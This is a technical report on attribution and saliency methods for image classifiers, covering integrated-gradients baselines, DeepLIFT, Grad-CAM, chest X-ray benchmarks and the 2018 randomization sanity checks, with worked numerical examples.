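Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a single-colour baseline. One is the image farthest from the input, in which every pixel takes the extreme value most distant from its original value. This ensures that no pixel gets zero attribution just because it matches the baseline. But the resulting image is a kind of negative of the photograph, so it contains too much information to represent the absence of information.

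A blurred copy of the photograph, an idea borrowed from Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks, looks more like missing information to a person, but using it as the baseline biases the map towards fine detail. In a smooth area, each pixel is close to the average of its neighbours, so blurring hardly changes it and its attribution is near zero. The plain side of a car could therefore disappear from the map while its lettering stood out.

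A baseline of random noise does not favour any one colour, but some image pixels may match it by chance, which leaves gaps in the map. Averaging the maps from many random baselines fills these gaps. The baselines can also be training photographs, which resemble the network's usual inputs more than noise does. Averaging over baselines can give a different result from using a single baseline of the average colour. For two white pixels in the saturation example, a grey baseline gives (0, 0), because grey already gets the full score. Averaging over uniformly random baselines gives each pixel about 0.08, because some of those baselines are dark enough to score less than 1.

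Averaged baselines also have drawbacks. They need more samples before the values stabilize, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that baselines drawn from the training data often exaggerate the importance of irrelevant background.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by making maps for 1,000 correctly classified images, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with an average value or a blurred one, and recording how fast the class score fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring, so part of a baseline's success may come from its resemblance to the replacement pixels. In another test, they covered a box around the centre of mass of each map. All the baselines performed about the same, only slightly better than a map of pure noise, probably because most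 of the objects were near the middle of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline.

For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a more specific baseline, a counterfactual in which the patient's data is altered so that the model reaches a different conclusion. A perfect counterfactual may not exist, but the paper proves that the closer an approximation is to it, the smaller the upper limit on the map's error. The proof assumes that the perfect counterfactual is the correct baseline, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

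Other variants keep the baseline and change the path. In Guided Integrated Gradients, the derivatives along the way determine the path. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it, so it never passes through dimmed copies of the image. As Sarpong and Commey explain, any smooth path between the same two images gives the same total but can divide it differently among the pixels.

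### DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) also compares the image with a baseline but needs no path. It runs the network on both images and records how much each neuron's input and output differ between the two. In the backward pass, its "Rescale" rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of the output difference to the input difference. In the saturation example, going from a black baseline to two white pixels lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. The map is (0.5, 0.5), the same as with integrated gradients. A second rule, "RevealCancel", deals with inputs whose effects oppose each other.

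DeepLIFT is complete and much cheaper, since it takes one backward pass where integrated gradients may take hundreds. But it can fail implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks with identical outputs:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), *f* and *g* both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for *f* and (2, −1) for *g*, because the two networks subtract the 1 at different stages and ratios of differences do not obey the chain rule.

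Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to LRP. The objection applies to versions that pass the biases' share of the relevance on to the inputs. The version that equals gradient × input returns (3, −1) for both networks, so it is invariant, but these values add up to 2, while the score is 1.

Gradient SHAP combines integrated gradients with averaged baselines. It repeatedly draws a baseline *x′* from the data and a random α between 0 and 1, and averages

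(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)]

Each draw needs only one gradient, because the same average covers both the path and the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues call this calculation "expected gradients" and point out that it closely resembles SmoothGrad multiplied by the input if the baselines are noisy copies of the photograph. "SHAP" refers to Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. Computing them exactly would require switching the pixels from baseline to photograph one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in score that each pixel causes.

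### Do the axioms single out one method?

The table compares several methods on the three axioms. For occlusion, it assumes that the fill is the same as the baseline.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | no |
| Gradient × input | no | yes | not in general |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | yes | yes | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | no | yes |
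| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes |

Integrated gradients shares the last pattern with Shapley values and with every method that integrates along another fixed path. To narrow the choice, Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement: two pixels must get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they are equal to each other in both the photograph and the baseline. Among single-path methods, only integrating along the straight line guarantees this.

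Shapley values average over many paths and also satisfy symmetry, but they can disagree with integrated gradients. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because the first input is the smaller one all along the straight path. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because neither input raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They argue against Shapley values for images on practical grounds, since a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network, many of them on strange mixtures of photograph and baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies other sets of axioms that lead to integrated gradients, but these do not determine the baseline.

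Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They consider any method that is complete, gives zero to unused pixels, and is linear, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps. They prove that, for smooth models, such a method must equal the gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. They suggest that the known faults of gradient × input may therefore carry over to every such method.

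That conclusion is safe only for nearly linear models. In the saturation example, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so the entire map comes from the remainder. The limit on the remainder also grows with the number of inputs, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 of them.

For an exactly linear model, however, these axioms allow only one attribution, and it can mislead. In the camera and shadow example, with a baseline of zero, the shadow must receive a value of 0.4, even though it carries no information about the target. Haufe and colleagues therefore list integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables. Wang and colleagues caution that the axioms may be desirable but not enough to make an explanation useful.

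### What complete and linear maps cannot show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a person can use a map to answer a specific question about the model, such as whether a small change to a pixel would raise or lower the score. They proved that, for flexible enough classes of models, no complete and linear method can guarantee a better answer than random guessing, however the person reads the map. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply, and integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

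Two networks with a single pixel show why:

S₁ = x

S₂ = 2x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both networks give a score of 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so with a black baseline any complete method assigns the white pixel a value of 1 in both cases. But darkening the white pixel slightly lowers the first network's score and raises the second's, because the second network's score peaks at a brightness of 0.75. The map records the total change in score between the baseline and the image, and a flexible network can behave in any way near the image and still produce the same total by compensating elsewhere on the path.

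The theorem shows that satisfying the axioms does not make a map informative about the model's behaviour near the image. Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests that it shows the axioms contradict one another, but integrated gradients satisfies them all. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on images, and all the methods they tried came close to random guessing. They recommend stating the question first, then answering it directly by changing the input and running the model again.

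Defenders of these methods can reply that integrated gradients was not designed to answer the question the theorem tests. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution as a comparison. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare it with a case in which the cause was absent, and the baseline represents that case. On this view, a value of 1 for the pixel is correct for both networks, because changing it from black to white raised both scores by 1. Sarpong and Commey likewise regard each map as valid for its own baseline, and they ask researchers to report the baseline along with the map.

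The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it involves a large concession. Few people who look at a heatmap of a photograph want a comparison with a black image, and many will take a bright area as a prediction of what would happen if that area changed.

A second reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It does not apply to linear models, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that one score per feature cannot describe a highly nonlinear function. But the same paper proves that such scores also fail for some very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. A single score for the two bicycle wheels would avoid the conflict between their separate effects and their joint effect.

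In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already rules out. For data in tables, they prove that the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. Similarly, if the slope of a one-pixel network can never exceed 1, its score can rise by 1 between black and white only by climbing steadily all the way, which rules out the second network. Günther and colleagues note that their result fits the cleaner gradient maps of adversarially trained image classifiers, but they leave images to future work.

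## Grad-CAM and its test on chest X-rays

Grad-CAM traces a class score back only to the last convolutional layer, whereas integrated gradients traces it to the pixels. The result is a blurry heatmap over part of the image. This heatmap moves when the chosen class changes, whereas the outlines from guided backpropagation hardly move. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review, lists Grad-CAM among the methods used frequently in medical studies, because its heatmaps are easy to display. Chest X-rays have become a common test of such maps because radiologists can outline a disease on an X-ray.

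### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015. CAM only works on networks that average each feature map from the last convolutional layer to a single number, a step called global average pooling, and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Standard ResNets and DenseNets do this, but VGG networks do not.

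Averaging and weighting can happen in either order. If the feature maps are A₁, A₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then, leaving out any bias,

S = average over all positions of (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

The part in brackets has one value for each position, and these values form the CAM map.

For example, suppose there are two 2 × 2 feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1. The first has a 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 4 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Each map averages 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The CAM map has 8 at the top left, −4 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so its average over the four positions is also 1. The map therefore divides the score exactly among the positions in the last layer.

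Researchers have to rebuild and retrain a network with different final layers before they can use CAM on it. After this change, VGG-16's top label was wrong for 33.4% of ImageNet photographs, up from 30.4%. The map also describes the rebuilt network rather than the original.

### From weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by using gradients in place of the weights:

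1. Run the network on the image and choose a class score *S*.
2. Compute the derivative of *S* with respect to every number in the last convolutional layer's feature maps.
3. Average the derivatives over each feature map. The average, αₖ, is the weight of feature map *k*.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
5. Apply a ReLU to the sum.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

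Steps 3 to 5 amount to

Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

If the network ends in global average pooling, the derivative is the same at every position of a feature map and equals the CAM weight divided by the number of positions. Grad-CAM then gives the positive part of the CAM map, apart from a constant factor that disappears when the map is scaled for display.

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other objects in the photograph, and they found that the maps located objects less accurately without it. But the ReLU also removes evidence against the class from the map. In the example above, the −4 at the bottom right becomes 0, the same value as for a position that had no effect on the score.

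The maps are also coarse. In VGG-16, the last feature maps have 14 × 14 positions, so each value covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. Enlarging the map smoothly hides the squares but adds no information. Each value also depends on an area 196 pixels across, much larger than the square beneath it, so a bright spot on the map need not lie over the pixels that caused it. Earlier layers have finer feature maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that in ResNets, maps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing one class from another.

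### Evidence from photographs

On the ImageNet localization task, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps of VGG-16 had a top-5 error of 46.4%. Boxes from Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps of the same network had an error of 51.5%, even though their method also used an outlining algorithm. The Grad-CAM method only thresholded each map at 15% of its highest value.

This test records where people see the object, so Selvaraju and colleagues also measured faithfulness by comparing the maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the positions. This supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method, but 0.254 is weak agreement. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because it can miss redundant evidence and its results can depend on the fill colour.

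Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It classified only 82% of the test images correctly, and the Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, which supports their interpretation of the maps. Counting the men and women would also have revealed the imbalance, but the team knew to check for it because of the maps.

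Selvaraju and colleagues also slightly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly, and the researchers count this as robustness. But it also means that a map for a class to which the network gives almost no probability can look as strong as the map for the top-scoring class, because scaling a map for display removes information about how large the evidence was.

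### Guided Grad-CAM

To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, keeps the sharp outlines from guided backpropagation only where the Grad-CAM map is bright.

In a test of Grad-CAM, 43 online workers saw maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object. Each map was for one of the two, and the workers were asked which. They answered correctly for 61% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44% of the guided backpropagation maps. Guessing would be right half of the time. Combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation therefore added some information about the class.

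All the fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM map comes from guided backpropagation. In a map for "tiger cat", the cat's stripes stand out, but guided backpropagation would outline them for almost any class. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the stripes as important for predicting this kind of cat. They may be, but the map supports only the weaker claim that the network used the area around them. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests with random weights, but Guided Grad-CAM failed them.

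### The averaging problem

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, but a network may treat the same feature differently in different places. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that averaging the gradients can therefore highlight places the network did not use. Their remedy, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

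HiResCAM = (∂S/∂A₁) × A₁ + (∂S/∂A₂) × A₂ + …

Each position is multiplied separately. The table shows the difference for a single 2 × 2 feature map that is active only at the top left. The average of the four gradients is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
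| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the network ends in a single weighted sum, the gradients are its weights and the score is −1. Only the top left position affects the score, and it lowers the score. HiResCAM assigns that position −1, while Grad-CAM highlights it as evidence for the class. Grad-CAM++, a later version designed for photographs with several objects of the same class, replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. It would highlight the top left too, because it discards the negative gradient there.

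HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's values add up to the score, apart from the bias. With more than one such layer, as in VGG-16, this is no longer guaranteed, and saturation can hide evidence as it does with gradient × input. Even with the guarantee, the values are for positions in those feature maps, and it remains uncertain which pixels each position depends on.

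The averaging problem cannot arise in networks with global average pooling, because all the gradients within a feature map are equal. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same map in these networks. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without this pooling step.

Draelos and Carin then measured each map's overlap with hand-marked outlines of objects in 1,449 photographs, using the same measure as Mahendran and Vedaldi. For the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. For most classes, online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM therefore scored higher and looked better to people, even though it misrepresents the network's final calculation. Draelos and Carin suggest that its averaging spreads the highlight beyond the area the network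 used, which happens to cover more of the object. They argue that researchers should never use overlap with an object to judge whether an explanation is correct.

### Seven methods against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, made the largest comparison of this kind in chest radiology covered in this report. They trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays, using only labels that listed the findings in each image. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4. They ran DeepLIFT, LRP, occlusion and Eigen-CAM on DenseNet121 alone. Eigen-CAM produces the same map for every class. Each model was an ensemble of 30 networks.

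Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten kinds of finding on the test X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings independently, to show how closely experts agree. Saporta and colleagues scored both the maps and the second group of radiologists on their overlap with the reference outlines, as in Draelos and Carin's test, after using a threshold to turn each map into a definite area. They also measured the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's highest point, or the single point that the radiologists chose, lay inside the reference outline. They included only X-rays in which the network had detected the finding, so that its wrong diagnoses would not count against the maps.

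Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 was generally the best combination, but it did worse than the radiologists. Its average overlap was 24.0% lower in the published version of the study and 26.6% lower in a preprint. Its hit rate was 29.4% lower, with significantly lower rates for seven of the ten findings and significantly higher rates for none.

The gap was largest for lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 65.9% lower. The gap was generally widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from a coarse map. But Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly better than the radiologists' for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The radiologists had their lowest hit rate on consolidation, so the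 human benchmark there was easier to beat.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, repeated the test on the same X-rays with a newer network, EfficientNetV2-S. They also built a network that needs no separate attribution method. It cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one separately, and averages the scores, so each patch's score shows how much it contributed to the final score. The table gives the hit rates, with the radiologists' figures taken from Saporta and colleagues.

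| Finding | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Patch network | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (unusually white area) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Consolidation | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Widened heart and central chest | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
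| Lung lesion | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The figures for pneumothorax and lung lesions are very uncertain. Grad-CAM's 95% confidence intervals are 0 to 0.50 for pneumothorax and 0 to 0.44 for lung lesions. The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. Grad-CAM++ had a lower mean hit rate than Grad-CAM but a slightly better overlap for correctly detected findings (0.238 against 0.227).

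### What a miss shows

When a map misses the radiologist's outline, either the map misrepresents the network or the network relies on something outside the outline. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to tell apart. They found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident, which may mean some misses come from the network. But large, obvious findings could also be easier both to diagnose and to locate.

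The patch network classified the ten findings about as well as the ordinary network. Both had an average AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patch network's map comes directly from the scores that make up its answer, yet the map's highest point missed the radiologists' outline about half of the time. A map can therefore miss the outline often even when the network is accurate and the map is faithful to it. It is unknown how much of Grad-CAM's shortfall arises because the ordinary network also relies on areas outside the outlines, since the two networks may use different parts of the image.

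A miss can be harmless when the finding is an enlarged heart. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists mark the whole heart, while maps tend to highlight the edges that best reveal its size. Both are reasonable ways to locate the finding, but a map whose highest point falls just outside the edge counts as a miss.

Grad-CAM's results for support devices are more suspicious. DenseNet121 detected the devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was only 0.357 and its overlap 0.163. The patch network found them far more often than Grad-CAM did on EfficientNetV2-S, so local information is evidently enough to detect them. The coarseness of the Grad-CAM map is a likely cause of the low scores, although the ordinary networks may also have used other signs that a patient had a device. Averaging the gradients probably isn't the cause, since a standard DenseNet121 ends in global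 average pooling.

A high score can also mislead, as it would for the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. In Wienholt and colleagues' medical version, a network detects fractures entirely from a letter on the X-ray, so a map that highlighted bones at random would score better than a faithful one. Something similar happened with a real X-ray in their study, on which the networks wrongly detected pneumothorax. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and the patch network's map all highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to drain air from around the lung. The maps were useful because they marked the tube rather than a disease.

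Some tests avoid the problem by comparing the map with the network instead of with a radiologist's markings. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used both kinds of test, and all eight methods failed at least one criterion. Five failed a test with random weights on a dataset for outlining abnormalities, and two failed it on a dataset for detecting them. These failures are evidence against the methods regardless of where the disease is.

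In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to recognise. The AUROC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6%, but its maps did not change. This suggests that the maps had little connection to the output, though a network could also use the same region of an image and produce a different output.

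### How researchers use the maps now

Many medical studies still treat agreement with radiologists as validation. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. With the maps on screen, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, they had already assessed the same images without the maps, so part of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. The maps could also help radiologists find tumours without showing what the network used.

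Other researchers now add checks on the network itself. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. They made Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps, tested them by deletion and insertion, and checked that the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights. Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, used Grad-CAM with similar checks to see whether a network identified trees by their bark or by the background.

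Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that their network's predictions follow the signing hand. Even if the maps are accurate, they show only where in the image the evidence is. The network classified 96.4% of test images correctly when the same people could appear in both training and testing, but only 85.2% when the test images came from six people who were not in the training data. It may have learned features of particular people's hands along with the signs, and a heatmap over the hand would look the same either way.

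## The 2018 randomization experiments: maps that ignore the learned weights

Ahmed and Syfullah checked their sign-language maps by giving the network random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had introduced this test eight years earlier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights and biases store what it learns from its training data. With random numbers in their place, the network can only guess, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the network learned.

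A map that ignores the learned weights can't help find a network's mistakes. Suppose one network recognises huskies by the snow, and another with the same layers recognises them by the animal. The method gives both networks the same map, so the map can't show which one is faulty. Random weights can also themselves be a fault. In *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) considers someone who accidentally resets part of a trained network before using it.

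The same reasoning applies to the labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those maps would not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

The ImageNet experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional classifier whose five most probable classes include the correct one for 93.9% of test images. Adebayo and colleagues also trained two kinds of small network, one with two convolutional layers and one with only fully connected layers, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. On the digits, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, and the fully connected network classified 98.7% correctly.

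The parameter randomization test has two versions:

- **Cascading randomization** starts at the output. The researchers reset the last layer to random numbers and make new maps, then reset the next layer down as well, and continue until nothing learned remains. Inception v3 took 17 stages, because they reset its larger blocks of layers as units.
- **Single-layer randomization** resets one layer or block and leaves the trained values everywhere else.

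The second version helps to locate the effect. In a cascade, every layer above the one being reset is already random, so it is hard to tell how much a map depends on that layer alone. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

In the label randomization test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the shuffled labels had no relation to the images, the network had to memorize them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both. They ran this test only on the digits and the clothes.

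The two tests complement each other. A network with random weights is untrained, so its maps might differ from the original network's for reasons unrelated to the task. A network trained on shuffled labels has had the same kind of training as the original, but has learned no general rule for telling a 3 from an 8.

### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and also numerically, scaling each map to run from −1 to 1 and applying four similarity measures.

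Two of them are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which replaces the values in each map with their ranks and then correlates the ranks. A result of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. One version ranks the signed values and the other ranks the absolute values. Suppose four pixels have the values (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomization and (4, 3, −2, −1) afterwards. The absolute values are in the same order, so their correlation is 1, but two signs have flipped, which lowers the signed correlation to 0.2.

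The third measure is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares the maps through a small window, here 5 × 5 pixels, that slides across both:

SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + c)(2s₁₂ + d)] / [(m₁² + m₂² + c)(v₁ + v₂ + d)]

*m₁* and *m₂* are the average values in the two windows, *v₁* and *v₂* are the variances, *s₁₂* is the covariance, and *c* and *d* are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all window positions, and it equals 1 for identical maps.

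The fourth measure compares the outlines in two maps. Each map is divided into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, and a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records how strongly the values in each cell change in each direction. The measure is the ordinary correlation between the two maps' histograms. SSIM and HOG suit natural images, so the researchers used them only for ImageNet.

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, used only rank correlation, on the grounds that people mainly use a map to see which parts of the image rank highest. Its curves average results over 200 images per dataset, and the ImageNet images came from ten classes.

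As a check, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four similarity measures were within 0.005 of zero. The highest similarity between two maps of pure noise was 0.078, on the HOG measure. A high score is therefore not a coincidence. But noise is a very low standard, because any two maps may have something in common just because they are of the same photograph. Comparing maps from two separately trained networks would have been more useful.

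The measures are still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading test with the HOG correlation and the rank correlation of absolute values, but omits SSIM because later work found that its scores can stay misleadingly high.

### Results for each method

**The gradient and Grad-CAM** passed. Their maps changed markedly once the output layer was randomized, and still differed from the originals as randomization reached lower layers. But Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure used. On Inception v3, its SSIM values stayed among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation, possibly because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often contain large areas of zeros, and SSIM treats two windows full of zeros as identical.

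The workshop paper had been less favourable to the gradient. It reported that gradient and integrated gradients maps at first became less similar to the originals, but then stayed remarkably consistent as the weights in the middle blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The full paper, which replaced it, classes the gradient as sensitive to the weights. Sensitivity is a matter of degree, though, because there is no agreed level of similarity at which a method fails.

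**Guided backpropagation** did worst. Its maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, although randomizing the lower layers does distort them. Even with every weight random, the map still looks very similar to the input image. The first version of the paper reported that the maps did not change however many layers were random, but Adebayo and colleagues later published a correction.

The corrected result is still damaging because the higher layers decide between the classes. A map that depends only on the lower layers can show what patterns are in the picture, but not which of them produced the network's answer. The result also agrees with the theory that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. In a later test of 17 methods on VGG-16, Adebayo found the same insensitivity to higher layers in the deconvolutional network and some versions of LRP.

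Adebayo and colleagues trained a network, Inception v4, to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. For one X-ray, they show two guided backpropagation maps, one from the trained network and one from the same network with all its weights randomized. The maps are almost impossible to tell apart, so a doctor who saw the second would have no reason to suspect that it came from an untrained network.

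**Guided Grad-CAM** also appeared to fail, but this result is less certain. Its map is the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, so it should change when the Grad-CAM map changes, even if the guided backpropagation map does not. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper was published, noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical to the guided backpropagation pictures, pixel for pixel. In one case, the Grad-CAM map was zero in a corner of the image but the product there was not, which suggests an error in the code. The reviewer saw only the submitted version, but the published paper still reports that the Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change.

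**Integrated gradients and gradient × input** gave mixed results. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a small bird called a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomized. The measures based on absolute values or outlines also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still marked the bird, but their division into evidence for and against the class became arbitrary.

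Whether the two methods pass therefore depends on how people use them. A program that reads the signed values would detect the change, but a person looking at an absolute-value map might not notice it, and would still see a bird in the expected place.

Randomizing a single layer at a time gave similar results. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps kept the structure of the image.

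### Networks trained on shuffled labels

The label test separated the methods in much the same way. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches.

Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still looked plausible. For a handwritten zero, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels gave positive values to most of the digit, as if the network had recognised its shape. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, many values changed sign but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst relying on visual inspection could mistake these maps for genuine explanations.

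This test is harder to interpret than the one with random weights. A NIPS reviewer pointed out that a network could memorize an image using the same features it would use to classify the image. The curve at the top of a particular 7, for example, might serve both purposes. A faithful map would then highlight the same pixels for both networks, so finding no change would not show that the map is unfaithful. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see a difference.

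The small datasets also limit the result. Digits are white strokes on a black background, so a map has few places to highlight, and methods that multiply by the input cannot highlight the background at all. Adebayo and colleagues saw similar effects with the clothing images, but they did not train a network on shuffled ImageNet labels.

### Why the outline survives in products with the image

Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both multiply a pixel's value, *xᵢ*, by a derivative or an average of derivatives, *gᵢ*. Only *gᵢ* depends on the network. In absolute value, the logarithm of the product is a sum:

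log |xᵢ × gᵢ| = log |xᵢ| + log |gᵢ|

Randomizing the weights changes the second term but not the first. If the first term varies a lot across the image and the second has no clear pattern, what a viewer sees comes mainly from the image.

The table shows an extreme case, with four black pixels, two white ones and two sets of unrelated derivatives.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
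| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 5 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 4 | 2 | −6 | −3 | 2 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Product, random network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 |

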